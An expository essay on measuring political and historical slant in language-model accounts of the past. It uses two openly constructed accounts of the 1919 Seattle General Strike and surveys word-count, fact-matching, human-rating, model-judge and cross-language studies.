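People told rival versions of the Seattle strike while it was going on. The facts below come from Gold's encyclopedia entry *The Seattle General Strike of 1919*, web pages from the Civil Rights and Labor History Consortium, a slideshow from the University of Washington, a retrospective in The Seattle Times, and Williams's essay *Ole Hanson's Fifteen Minutes of Fame*.

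- Shipyard owners offered a small raise to skilled crafts but would not discuss one for less-skilled workers. The shipyard workers struck in January 1919.
- Members of other unions voted to join them. The Central Labor Council, which coordinated the city's unions, set the date, and 65,000 workers walked out on 6 February.
- Socialists held some of the unions' leadership posts.
- Strikers served 20,000 to 30,000 meals a day, and unarmed war veterans from the unions patrolled the streets.
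- The council refused to let the city's electric utility run at full capacity.
- Mayor Ole Hanson threatened martial law. The police chief deputised nearly 3,000 men, and Army troops took up position.
- National union officers withheld funds and threatened to revoke the charters of striking locals.
- The strike stayed peaceful and ended on 11 February. The shipyard workers got no raise.

The two accounts that follow are illustrations composed from this list and from words spoken at the time. Neither comes from a model or a historian. One is sympathetic to the strikers:

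> When shipyard owners refused a raise for less-skilled workers, Seattle's unions voted to stand by the workers. On 6 February 1919, 65,000 people stopped work. Strikers served up to 30,000 meals a day and unarmed veterans kept the peace. A plasterer said that if the shipyard workers lost, "our turn would come next". The mayor threatened martial law. The strike won no raise, but working people had shown that they could run a city.

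The other is sympathetic to the city authorities:

> On 6 February 1919, radical union leaders brought Seattle to a standstill by calling out 65,000 workers over a shipyard pay dispute. They refused to let the city's electric plant run at full capacity. "The anarchists in this community shall not rule its affairs," Mayor Ole Hanson declared. Police deputised nearly 3,000 men, and troops took up position. Within days the strikers went back without a raise. Hanson had held firm, and order returned without bloodshed.

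The pro-strike account includes the meals and the patrols but not the electricity dispute, and the pro-city account does the reverse. Both leave out the national union officers, whose threats would spoil the first account's story of solidarity and, in the second, take some of the credit for ending the strike away from Hanson. An omission that suits both sides is hard to notice because comparing the two accounts does not reveal it.

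The order in which an account presents events affects who seems to be responding to whom. The pro-strike account opens with the owners' refusal, which makes the strike look like a response, while the pro-city account opens with a city at a standstill, which makes the use of police and troops look like the response.

The subjects of the sentences differ too. In the pro-strike account, the unions vote and 65,000 people stop work. In the pro-city account, which omits the vote, union leaders call the workers out. Newspapers in 1919 did something similar for Hanson. Williams quotes the New York Times, which wrote, "Mayor Hanson acted. The revolution failed." The Times didn't state that he caused the failure, but few readers would conclude otherwise. Williams thinks the press exaggerated his part, since two of his deadlines passed before individual unions began to drop out.

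The labels "working people" and "veterans" are warmer than "radical union leaders", although Socialists did hold some of the posts. "Anarchists" is harsher still, and the pro-city writer can use it without defending it because it is Hanson's word. Quoting an opponent can slant an account just as effectively. Hanson also told the New York Times that death would be the strikers' "portion" if they carried on, and a pro-strike writer with a little more space would probably include that.

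The accounts also give different causes for the strike's start and end. The pro-strike account blames the owners, while describing the start as "a shipyard pay dispute" blames nobody for it and implies that union leaders escalated it. In his own version, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, Hanson credits his proclamation with ending the strike. He says crowds flocked to City Hall within fifteen minutes of its appearance and declares, "The strike was broken!" Gold gives more weight to fear of bloodshed and to the national unions. A careful writer would tell the reader that historians weigh these causes differently, but a chatbot may not. When a historian writing in NACBS's *Back to Basics?* asked ChatGPT what caused the British Empire's growth, ChatGPT answered confidently and without caveats, although it repeatedly hedged its medical answers.

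The endings are the least factual part of both accounts. One says that working people had shown they could run a city, which is a matter of judgement. The other says "order returned", which implies that order had been lost, though the streets were calm. Both endings resemble what newspapers printed in 1919. The unions' newspaper, the Union Record, called the strike "one very definite step" towards a great change in how industry was run, while newspapers elsewhere ran headlines saying that Seattle had been saved from revolution.

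### Slant and smoothing

Chatbots also tend to make their material blander, which can look like slant to someone who knows what is missing. Jan Burzlaff's complaint about ChatGPT's summaries of Holocaust testimony is mainly about this blandness. He used testimonies recorded in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut in 1995 and, according to Scimex, found that the model wrote coherent summaries but handled contradiction badly. Survivors break off, fall silent or contradict themselves, and a summary that smooths this over loses part of the evidence.

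Burzlaff argues that a model that fails with accounts of the most extreme suffering will distort subtler histories too. That does not quite follow, because smoothing does the most damage where emotional detail matters most, and a summary of a tariff dispute may lose very little. His evidence is also one historian's close reading, which can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

One way to separate smoothing from slant is to check whether the account tones down both sides. The Union Record wrote of Hanson's "idiotic, slanderous, vicious and silly mouthings". An account of Seattle that drops both this insult and Hanson's threat of death is duller but no more partisan, while dropping only the threat makes Hanson look better. The check is harder to apply to a massacre, where nearly all the violent detail concerns what one side did, so toning everything down equally would still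 favour the perpetrators. Models can also exaggerate. *Who Holds the Pen?*, by Lamia, Hossain and Khan, studied this as "caricature" in retellings of 197 historical events.

*An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of museum and heritage questions, shows why the categories need to stay separate. The researchers asked five small open models 1,066 questions, limited answers to 70 words, and sorted the faults into eight types, two of which concern slant. "Historical bias" means emphasising some aspects of an event while playing down or omitting others. For example, a model wrote that an American museum had purchased its Benin Bronzes, and played down their looting by British forces in a colonial war. Both can be true, because the museum could have bought the bronzes after they were looted. "Selective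 narration" means giving the dominant view and leaving out the alternatives. Asked about the removal of a Confederate general's statue, a model described it only as progress towards racial justice and did not mention the argument that removal erases Southern history.

More than 65 percent of the answers had at least one fault, but that figure includes faults other than slant. The most common were vague or off-topic answers, followed by wrong details. The models listed are base models, so frequent vague answers are to be expected. Historical bias varied greatly by subject. On monuments, artworks and other physical heritage, it appeared in about 15 percent of answers from the Llama and Mistral models and 22 percent from Baichuan and Yi. On folklore and customs, no model exceeded 3 percent.

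The statue example also depends on a disputable standard. Bu and colleagues treat an answer as deficient if it omits a view that some people hold, but including every such view does not make an account neutral. The direction of slant is also open to dispute. The statue answer leans left, but the title of a 2025 discourse analysis begins *ChatGPT's interpretation of contested memoryscapes favours the voice of current governments* and then lists capitalism and the far right as other beneficiaries.

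### Comparing words

The easiest way to measure slant is to count words. Suppose a researcher has 100 default accounts of strikes and 100 encyclopedia articles on the same strikes, with 50,000 words in each set, and wants to know which words the model uses more often than the encyclopedia does.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, used US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000 to show why the obvious calculations fail. Subtracting one party's word frequencies from the other's puts "the" at the top of the Republican list and "to" at the top of the Democratic one, because chance differences in frequency are largest for common words. Taking ratios gives too much weight to rare words. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby". Deleting common words first is a poor fix because the usual lists include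 "her", which matters in a debate about abortion.

Their solution compares the odds of each word in the two sets, after adding the same imaginary sample of ordinary text to both, and then divides by a measure of uncertainty:

- δ = ln[(*a* + *p*) / (*A* + *P* − *a* − *p*)] − ln[(*b* + *p*) / (*B* + *P* − *b* − *p*)]
- *z* = δ / √[1/(*a* + *p*) + 1/(*b* + *p*)]

Here *a* and *b* are the number of times the word appears in each set, and *A* and *B* are the total words in each. *P* is the size of the imaginary sample, and *p* is how often the word would appear in it, estimated from a large background collection. Statisticians call this sample an informative Dirichlet prior. It pulls the estimate towards no difference, most strongly when there is little real data. A positive δ means the model uses the word more than the encyclopedia does. *z* measures how far the difference stands out from chance,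 and researchers often use 1.96 as its cut-off.

With an imaginary sample of 5,000 words, three invented examples work out like this:

| Word | Model accounts | Encyclopedia articles | Imaginary sample | δ | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| solidarity | 60 | 20 | 2 | 1.04 | 4.2 |
| syndicalist | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.43 | 1.1 |

For "solidarity", δ is ln(62 / 54,938) − ln(22 / 54,978), or 1.04. The uncertainty is √(1/62 + 1/22), or 0.25, so *z* is about 4.2, and "solidarity" is the only word that passes the cut-off. Ranking by simple subtraction would have put "the" first, with 100 extra uses, and ranking by the odds alone would have put "syndicalist" first, based on only three uses.

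The method worked well on the Senate speeches. With the imaginary sample included, "alive", "infant" and "brutal" replaced words such as "the", "of" and "be" on the list of the twenty most Republican words. Republicans framed abortion around the baby and Democrats around the woman. A related method in the same paper identified "death tax" as a Republican term for what Democrats called the "estate tax", a clear case of slant by label.

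Word counts measure the other choices much less well. "The mayor threatened the strikers" and "The strikers threatened the mayor" contain the same words. If the model leaves out the unions' vote and the encyclopedia includes it, "voted" may score slightly higher for the encyclopedia, but the score does not show who voted or why it matters. If both leave it out, the omission does not affect the score. The formula also treats every use of a word as separate evidence, so one account that repeats "solidarity" thirty times can produce a high score by itself. Checking how many accounts contain the word guards against this.

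A high *z* also doesn't show which way a word leans. The researcher has to decide that "solidarity" is a left-wing word, or borrow a list from texts with known politics. A borrowed list may not suit the texts being studied. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) found that models trained on congressional speech transferred poorly to television news, and histories of strikes are presumably no closer to congressional speech than television news is.

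### Comparing facts with a reference account

Comparing a text with a reference account of the same event makes omissions easier to catch. It also removes differences that come from the subject alone, since any account of a strike will mention wages more than an account of a battle. Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as reference accounts, and others use news reports from outlets with different politics.

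*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) applies a careful version of the method to news. The researchers took paragraphs on the same question from sources with three different political stances and broke them into atomic facts, the smallest claims a reader could check separately. Annotators first decided whether each fact also appeared in either of the other two paragraphs, even in different words or in more or less detail. They then judged whether including each unmatched fact could change how readers understood the issue, using nine framing mechanisms adapted from AllSides, a company that rates the political lean of news outlets. An unmatched fact counted as biased only if it framed the issue, because an extra detail may have no political effect. Five people independently assessed 594 of the unmatched facts.

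Annotators using this method on the two Seattle accounts would find four shared facts: a dispute over shipyard pay, 65,000 workers out on 6 February, no raise, and no violence. Most of the other facts appear in only one account, and the annotators would probably mark the meals and the electricity dispute as framing. However, the match on "no violence" would hide a difference, because the pro-strike account credits unarmed veterans for the peace and the pro-city account credits Hanson. Matching facts also misses the order of the facts and the labels each account uses, so researchers need to rate those separately.

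The method also cannot find a fact that every source leaves out, such as the national union officers' threats, so the choice of reference matters. Even good references disagree. Gold counts 65,000 strikers, while the Civil Rights and Labor History Consortium gives 35,000 shipyard workers and 25,000 others, or 60,000 in total. Gold is also openly warm towards the strikers, calling their organisation "astonishing".

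### Ratings by people

A third approach is to ask readers to rate a text on a scale, such as one from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). Ratings are the most complete measure because readers can respond to everything at once, including order, tone and the last sentence. But a rating alone does not show which choice in the text produced it. Readers also do not notice when facts they don't know are left out, unless they have a reference account for comparison.

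People often disagree about slant. For *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three researchers experienced at the task marked biased words in short news statements. All three marked 119 words, and two of them marked another 97. Even the two most experienced researchers scored only 0.61 for agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They had detailed guidelines and were judging only words, so agreement about whole historical accounts may well be lower.

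Averaging over many raters helps if their errors differ, but not if they all share an outlook, as the American historians of 1900 did. Hiring enough people with different politics to read thousands of 500-word accounts is expensive, so most researchers now use a model judge for at least part of the work.

### How well model judges agree with people

Model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students and GPT-4.1 rated the same 100 answers on a five-point scale from rejection to endorsement. GPT-4.1 gave the same rating as one student 80 percent of the time and as the other 62 percent of the time. The students gave the same rating as each other 56 percent of the time and were within one point of each other 95 percent of the time.

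Left-right ratings are harder. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average rating from three model judges correlated at 0.626 with the average from three people, over 100 answers about policy. The researchers picked the kind of answers on which the judges agreed least. Even so, the judges' scores account for only about 39 percent of the variation in the human ones. That may be enough to detect a difference between two models over hundreds of answers, but not to label a single account. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) likewise found that its judge tracked overall trends in human ratings, while people had trouble agreeing on individual items.

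Agreement between human and model labels also depends on how obvious the politics are. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared the two kinds of labels for the ideology of news articles. On strongly partisan topics, both leaned in the same direction. On one group of election stories with little partisan signal, the model labels showed a pattern that the human labels did not, apparently because the models were reacting to surface cues. A default account of a 1919 strike is probably closer to those election stories than to a partisan column, since nobody asked the model to take a side.

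Two judges can also agree closely overall but disagree on particular topics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to label 27,828 answers. They gave the same label 93.9 percent of the time, and their stance scores correlated at 0.923 overall but only 0.400 on gun control. Label agreement was lowest on climate change, where the judges most often disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus as fact counts as taking a position. Historical accounts raise the same question. If an account names slavery as the main cause of the American Civil War, one judge may treat that as a political stance and another as the standard view of historians.

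Longer free text may be even harder to score. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three judges scored almost 23,000 open-ended answers as against, neutral or in favour. Any two judges chose the same category for 61 to 72 percent of answers, depending on the pair. They were usually within a point of each other on the underlying five-point scale, so many disagreements were about where neutral ends. Most default accounts are likely to fall near that boundary.

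### Whether model judges share the bias they rate

High agreement between judges would not prove their scores accurate, because judges trained on similar text could all make the same mistake. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges that had scored differently on politics in the study's own early tests: Grok-4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1-mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the centre. The judges agreed closely. As a check, they also rated one clearly left-leaning text, one clearly right-leaning text and one meant to be balanced. The average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5, on a scale where positive numbers are left-leaning.

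The score of +15.5 does not show that the judges lean left, because a left-leaning judge should find a balanced text neutral or slightly right-wing. The judges may associate a measured tone with the left, or the text may not have been balanced. It is hard to tell which from only one such text. All three judges gave it nearly the same score, so averaging them did not bring the result to zero.

Comparing each account with a reference reduces this problem. If a judge places every text 15 points too far left, the error cancels when the researcher subtracts the Wikipedia article's score from the score of the model's account. Some error remains if the judge treats the two texts differently. For example, it might recognise the Wikipedia article from its training and rate it as neutral because of its source. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* used GPT-4o to rate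 news segments and tested for this kind of memorisation. There is more reason to run such a test when the reference texts are famous.

Subtraction does not correct a judge that compresses the scale either. All the models that *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested on political stance softened strong positions towards neutral. A judge like this would understate the difference between a slanted account and its reference, so a finding of "no slant" would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

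A judge could also rate its own answers too favourably. *Clash of Languages* (2026) checked this by comparing each judge's ratings of its own answers with two other judges' ratings of the same answers. Gemini rated its own answers as even-handed less often than the other judges did, by 0.45 percentage points, so self-favouritism was not a problem there. This check doesn't rule out other kinds of bias, since a judge that rates its own answers fairly can still share the political bias of every model it rates.

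*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used several safeguards in its scoring. Its main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, came from a company whose models were not in the test. A second judge, GLM-4.7, rescored everything, both judges rated some answers with the country names hidden, and two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Hiding the names made little difference to the scores, which is good evidence that the judges were not just favouring particular countries. This check would be difficult to apply to historical accounts, because other details can identify the event. For example, a judge would still recognise Seattle from a description of 65,000 workers striking in a Pacific port in February 1919.

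### Judging history itself

These studies mostly concern current politics. In *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, Celli and Spathoulas (2025) gave models and people about a hundred short descriptions of decades, from the Roman Kingdom to modern Europe, and asked which phase of a historical cycle each belonged to. One version of the task had five labels, from growth through "elite overproduction" to crisis, and the other had three (rise, apex and decline). The models were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The people were Italian students with no training in history, three for each version.

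The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With five labels, the models scored 0.330 and the students 0.091. With three labels, the students scored slightly higher, at 0.253 compared with 0.228 for the models. When Celli and Spathoulas suggested a standard sequence of phases to start from, agreement on the five-label task was nearly equal, at 0.274 for the models and 0.258 for the students. They conclude that models can reach a higher consensus than people, which is true of the original five-label task but does not generalize well. All these scores are low. Earlier annotators of the same dataset reached 0.455 after a training session, so the students' low agreement may be due more to unfamiliarity with the theory than to political differences.

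The test for cultural bias uses a single decade, the 1960s in China. It counts "growth" as the unbiased label because, according to the theory and Chinese historians, a new culture was creating social cohesion. It counts "crisis" as Eurocentric. GPT-4 and Claude chose "growth", while Gemini and all the students chose "crisis". The split was the same in the three-label version, with "rise" in place of "growth" and "decline" in place of "crisis".

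The students had good reason for their answer, because the description they read mentioned violence, economic and educational decline, and millions of people purged or persecuted. A reader doesn't need a European prejudice to call that a crisis, and the Chinese Communist Party itself condemned the Cultural Revolution in 1981. If "growth" is not the neutral answer, the result shows only that two models applied the theory as its supporters do. Celli and Spathoulas had to assume the correct reading of a contested decade before they could score anyone's bias, and a model judge of historical accounts has to make the same kind of assumption. A stronger test would have historians from several countries and political traditions rate the same accounts without knowing who wrote them, and then check which historians each model judge most resembles.

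## How default accounts of the past vary by language and by model

Researchers can study latent bias by comparing answers to the same question, without first agreeing on a neutral account. Suppose they ask one model "What was the Seattle General Strike?" in English and in Russian, and the Russian answer gives the strikers more credit. The question contains no viewpoint in either language, so a viewpoint in the prompt can't explain the difference. The same is true when two models give different answers to the same English question.

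Differences between answers could come from chance or hidden instructions rather than training, and in a comparison between languages, the translation may also have changed the question. Researchers can avoid most hidden instructions by using the developer's API, which lets them write the system prompt themselves, but translation effects are harder to rule out.

### Nineteen models on 3,991 political figures

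In November and December 2024, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people, from wartime leaders to living activists. They published the results in January 2026 as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and Grok from the United States, Qwen and DeepSeek from China, and others from Russia, Europe and the Middle East. All are now about two years old, so the results are best read as a record of earlier models, not current ones.

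The team took the names from Pantheon, a database of notable people drawn from Wikipedia. They kept people born after 1850 who lived past 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They used each model only in the languages it supports, which gave 77 combinations of model and language.

Buyl and colleagues first asked a model for a default account of a person, using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" (the former US intelligence contractor who leaked details of mass surveillance). They then opened a new conversation with the same model, pasted in the description as something "someone wrote", and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, with five options from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own description as neutral. They chose this indirect method partly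 because models often refused when asked to evaluate a person morally.

Each model rated its own writing, which is a weakness of the method. If a general scores higher in Russian than in French, the Russian description may be more favorable, or the model may score Russian text more generously. The team decided against using a single model to judge all the descriptions because that model's ideology would have affected every score. Having every model rate every description would have helped separate the two effects, but it would have cost far more.

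The team also discarded answers in which the model refused or described someone who did not match the Wikipedia summary, along with people whom too few models could describe in a given language. This left 257,417 of 307,307 answers. Comparing only completed descriptions can miss differences in how often a model refuses in each language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which Google's Bard chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English.

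To find political patterns, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4 label each person with whichever of 61 ideology tags applied, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. They converted the five ratings to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each tag. For example, if a model rated its descriptions of three environmentalists as positive, positive and neutral, its score for environmentalism would be (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.67. Each combination of model and language had 61 averages.

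The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of scores varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. The first component explained 54.7 percent of the variation among the 77 combinations, and the researchers interpret it as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second explained 11.3 percent and ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. A map of these two directions therefore leaves out about a third of the variation. The percentages also do not separate the effect of language from that of the model, since both can move a combination along the same direction.

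Answers in English, French and Spanish were very similar, and relatively favourable to people associated with human rights and equality. Answers in Arabic were relatively favourable to free-market advocates, answers in Chinese were more favourable to China, and answers in Russian were more critical of the West.

However, these language averages cover different sets of models. The team tested the three Russian-made models only in Russian and English, so those models affect the Russian average but not the French one. Some of the apparent effect of language could therefore come from who made the models.

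Grouping the answers by the developer's region gave similar divisions. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Models from Arab countries were less favourable to these people and differed most from the rest, but there were only two, Jais and Silma. Chinese models were especially critical of China's critics. The researchers also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The people the American models described much more favourably were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models favoured were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both the language and the developer differ in that comparison, it shows how far apart two users' answers can be but not how much of the difference is due to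 each.

Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than the others to people associated with inclusion and sustainability. xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, the answers from Alibaba's Qwen had a more international outlook than those from Baidu's model.

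All these results are relative. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, writes that Grok "displayed tendencies toward conservative nationalism", but the study shows only that Grok was further in that direction than other American models. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be small in isolation but could matter because so many people will use these models.

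Comparing models with each other also cannot reveal a lean they all share. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested four popular models on 109 historical events, using paired accounts from American, British, Soviet and Chinese viewpoints, and found an overall lean towards the American view. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites several studies in which nearly all models had similar political leanings, including one that placed 96.3 percent of them in the libertarian left. This need not contradict the regional differences, since two models can both favour a generous welfare state and still describe a Hong Kong protest leader very differently.

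### Language or model?

*Clash of Languages*, from November 2026, avoids the problem of unequal groups by testing all 11 models in all 16 languages. Each model wrote supportive, opposing and neutral passages about 14 topics, such as immigration and democracy. The researchers then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its supportive and opposing passages in the same language.

The researchers divided the variation in these positions into a systematic part, due to language, topic and model, and the rest. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62 percent of the systematic part, topic alone for 26 percent, and everything to do with the model for 12 percent. But the systematic part was only 12 percent of the total, so language explained about 7 percent of all the variation. The remaining 88 percent was between passages by the same model on the same topic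 in the same language. They attribute it to the wording of the prompts, because it remained after they removed the randomness from the models' output.

A single answer in Thai and a single answer in English are weak evidence of a difference between the languages. The effect of language changed with the topic, so no language was more conservative on every topic. But models from different developers shifted in similar ways. The average pattern of ten models predicted the eleventh's with a correlation of 0.61.

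The finding that language matters about five times as much as the model depends on how the researchers measured position. They measured each model's neutral position relative to that model's own two extremes, so the method can miss a difference that affects everything a model writes. If one model is harsher about immigration than another in all three kinds of passage, the two could still have the same measured neutral position. Buyl and colleagues compared ratings across models without adjusting for each model's extremes, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

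*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models with a more conventional political quiz in English, Spanish and French. The models' broad classification was fairly stable, but their exact positions changed with the language. This fits the older finding that language matters, though neither of these newer studies asked models for an account of the past.

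### Who invented the radio?

Disputes over inventions are simpler to measure, because a researcher can check which names an answer contains. Russians credit Alexander Popov with inventing radio and celebrate him every year on Radio Day, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 21 such disputes to 11 models in 12 languages, using both open questions ("Who invented the radio?") and questions that offered two names. They asked each question five times without any other instructions, and analysed 75,896 answers.

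Two models labelled the answers, and neither labelled its own. They agreed 98.4 percent of the time on whether an answer named a given person, so this measure is far more reliable than most ratings of slant.

| Claimant | Invention | Associated language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
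| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Philipp Reis | Telephone | German | 65% | 51% |
| Choe Yun-ui | Movable-type printing | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99% | 98% |

Asking in Russian rather than another language raised the share of answers naming Popov by 37 percentage points. Bi Sheng's share rose 19 points in Chinese, and Santos-Dumont's rose 15 in Portuguese. The Wright brothers' share could hardly rise because nearly every answer already named them. Portuguese speakers therefore hear about both the Wrights and Santos-Dumont, while speakers of other languages are less likely to hear about Santos-Dumont.

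Across all the claimants, asking in the language associated with a claimant multiplied the odds of naming that person by 1.80, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as answer length. That would raise a 50 percent chance of being named to about 64 percent. For open questions alone, the odds ratio was 3.01, which would raise 50 percent to 75 percent. The overall figure probably understates the effect in ordinary use, because open questions are closer to what a curious user would ask, and the reported rates imply that only about a fifth of the answers were responses to them.

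Most answers acknowledged a dispute. Only 4.6 percent gave one person as the undisputed inventor without naming a rival, which Guey and colleagues call erasure. The rate was 11.2 percent for open questions and 3.1 percent for questions that offered two names. Answers about insulin had the highest rate, 23.6 percent, and often named the Canadian Frederick Banting without his Romanian rival, Nicolae Paulescu. The rate for radio was 0.8 percent, but an answer can mention a dispute, such as the one between Marconi and Nikola Tesla, and still leave out Popov.

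Models also differed in how often they presented one person as the undisputed inventor. Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus did so in 11 to 12 percent of answers, compared with 1 to 2 percent for a small Gemini model and a ByteDance model. Each pair includes one American and one Chinese model, so the developer's country does not explain the difference. Answer length explains some of the difference, since shorter answers have less room to mention rival inventors.

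The study shows that the language of a question can change which people appear in a default account. An answer can mention Popov without endorsing his claim to have built the first radio, and that dispute has no bearing on people's views of political issues such as taxation.

The language of a question can change the numbers a model gives as well as the names it uses. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked in Hebrew and Arabic about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and in Turkish and Kurdish about the Turkish-Kurdish conflict. The estimates were on average 27 percent lower (±11 percentage points) in the attacker's language than in the language of the group attacked. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current chatbot might look up the figures on the web,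 though it might also search in the language of the question and find the same disagreement there.

### Romanian history in four languages

*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested 13 models in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian on 14 statements that neighbouring countries dispute. A medieval historian helped word the statements. The models had to answer yes or no, then rate their agreement from 1 to 10, then write an essay of up to 500 words.

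On most statements, the languages gave similar answers. They agreed almost completely that the Romanian lands had been part of the Ottoman Empire to varying degrees, and that the wartime regime of Ion Antonescu was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust. Three results stood out on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the consensus across models and languages:

- Russian answers scored 0.15 on the statement that the early contributions of Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's last communist ruler, to the population's welfare were "irrefutable".
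- Russian answers scored 0.31 on the statement that population, language and culture continued in Dacia, a Roman province in what is now Romania, after the Romans withdrew.
- Hungarian answers scored 0.38 on the statement that Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918.

The Hungarian result is the easiest to explain. Hungary lost Transylvania to Romania after the First World War, and the region's population was central to both countries' claims. The Russian results are harder to explain. Continuity in Dacia supports the claim that Romanians descend from the Roman province's inhabitants, which is a bigger issue between Romania and Hungary than between Romania and Russia. If models picked up each country's position from training text in its language, Hungarian would be the more likely outlier. Cocu and colleagues found some of their largest gaps between Romanian and Hungarian answers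 on this statement, but the low Russian score suggests that national rivalry is not the whole explanation.

The models were also inconsistent within a single language. Across four identical runs, a model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time for 75 percent of statements in English and Hungarian, 78 percent in Romanian and 81 percent in Russian. Some models answered yes and then gave the same statement a low score out of ten. With only 13 models and one version of each statement, an outlier could reflect a few unstable models or the wording of a statement.

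*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) found that language had a weaker effect on answers to broader historical questions. Four models scored the state and society in five countries over time, first in English and then in a language tied to each country, such as Persian for Iran and Spanish for Chile. The researchers concluded that the historical record the models had learned mattered more than the language of the prompt. But they asked for the results in English, and the models often reasoned in English whatever the prompt's language. Someone who asks in Persian and gets an answer in Persian might see a larger difference.

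### Wikipedia's separate histories

A model may have learned about an event from different texts in each language. Wikipedia's language editions, for example, have separate editors, so their accounts of the same event can differ.

In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) examined the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, in which Wallachia, now part of Romania, fought Hungary in 1330. Together the articles had 119 citations, and only two sources appeared in more than one edition. The researchers used a Gemini model to label each citation as supporting a Romanian account of heroic defence, a Hungarian account of a treacherous trap, or neither. People who checked many of the labels mostly agreed with them.

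| Wikipedia edition | Citations supporting the Romanian account | Citations supporting the Hungarian account |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 91.1% | 2.2% |
| Hungarian | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| English | 31.8% | 0% |

The articles may share no sources simply because, as Creanga and colleagues point out, Romanian editors naturally cite historians who write in Romanian. Two articles could also agree on every fact without sharing a source. The labels are more informative, because they show that the Romanian article relies almost entirely on sources that support one side. But equal numbers of sources for each side would not prove an article fair. Wallachia won the battle, so an accurate article might well contain more support for some Romanian claims.

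One result from the Romanian-history study fits this pattern. The study also asked models to assess the statement that Moldavia and Wallachia formed by breaking away from the Kingdom of Hungary, which is close to the subject of Posada. Answers in Romanian conflicted with those in the other three languages more on this statement than on any other. This would be expected if Romanian training text resembles Romanian Wikipedia, but Cocu and colleagues did not examine training data, and one statement is weak evidence.

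Wikipedia articles also change over time. Creanga and colleagues scored versions from 2005 to 2024 for how strongly they supported the Romanian view. For Bessarabia, which the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940, the Romanian article's score fell from 76 out of 100 in 2010 to 55 in 2024. The Russian article's score had ranged between 30 and 65, then jumped to 72 in 2024. The team speculates that Russian editors became more critical of Soviet expansion after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Two models trained on Russian Wikipedia a few years apart could have learned from quite different accounts of the same annexation.

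*Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that editions differ mainly about their own countries' wars. It compared accounts of 158 wars in 20 editions, translating them all into English and scoring the verbs for how much power and initiative each side appeared to have. For example, "defeated" implies power, while "survived" implies vulnerability. When an edition's language community had not fought in a war, its account closely resembled the others.

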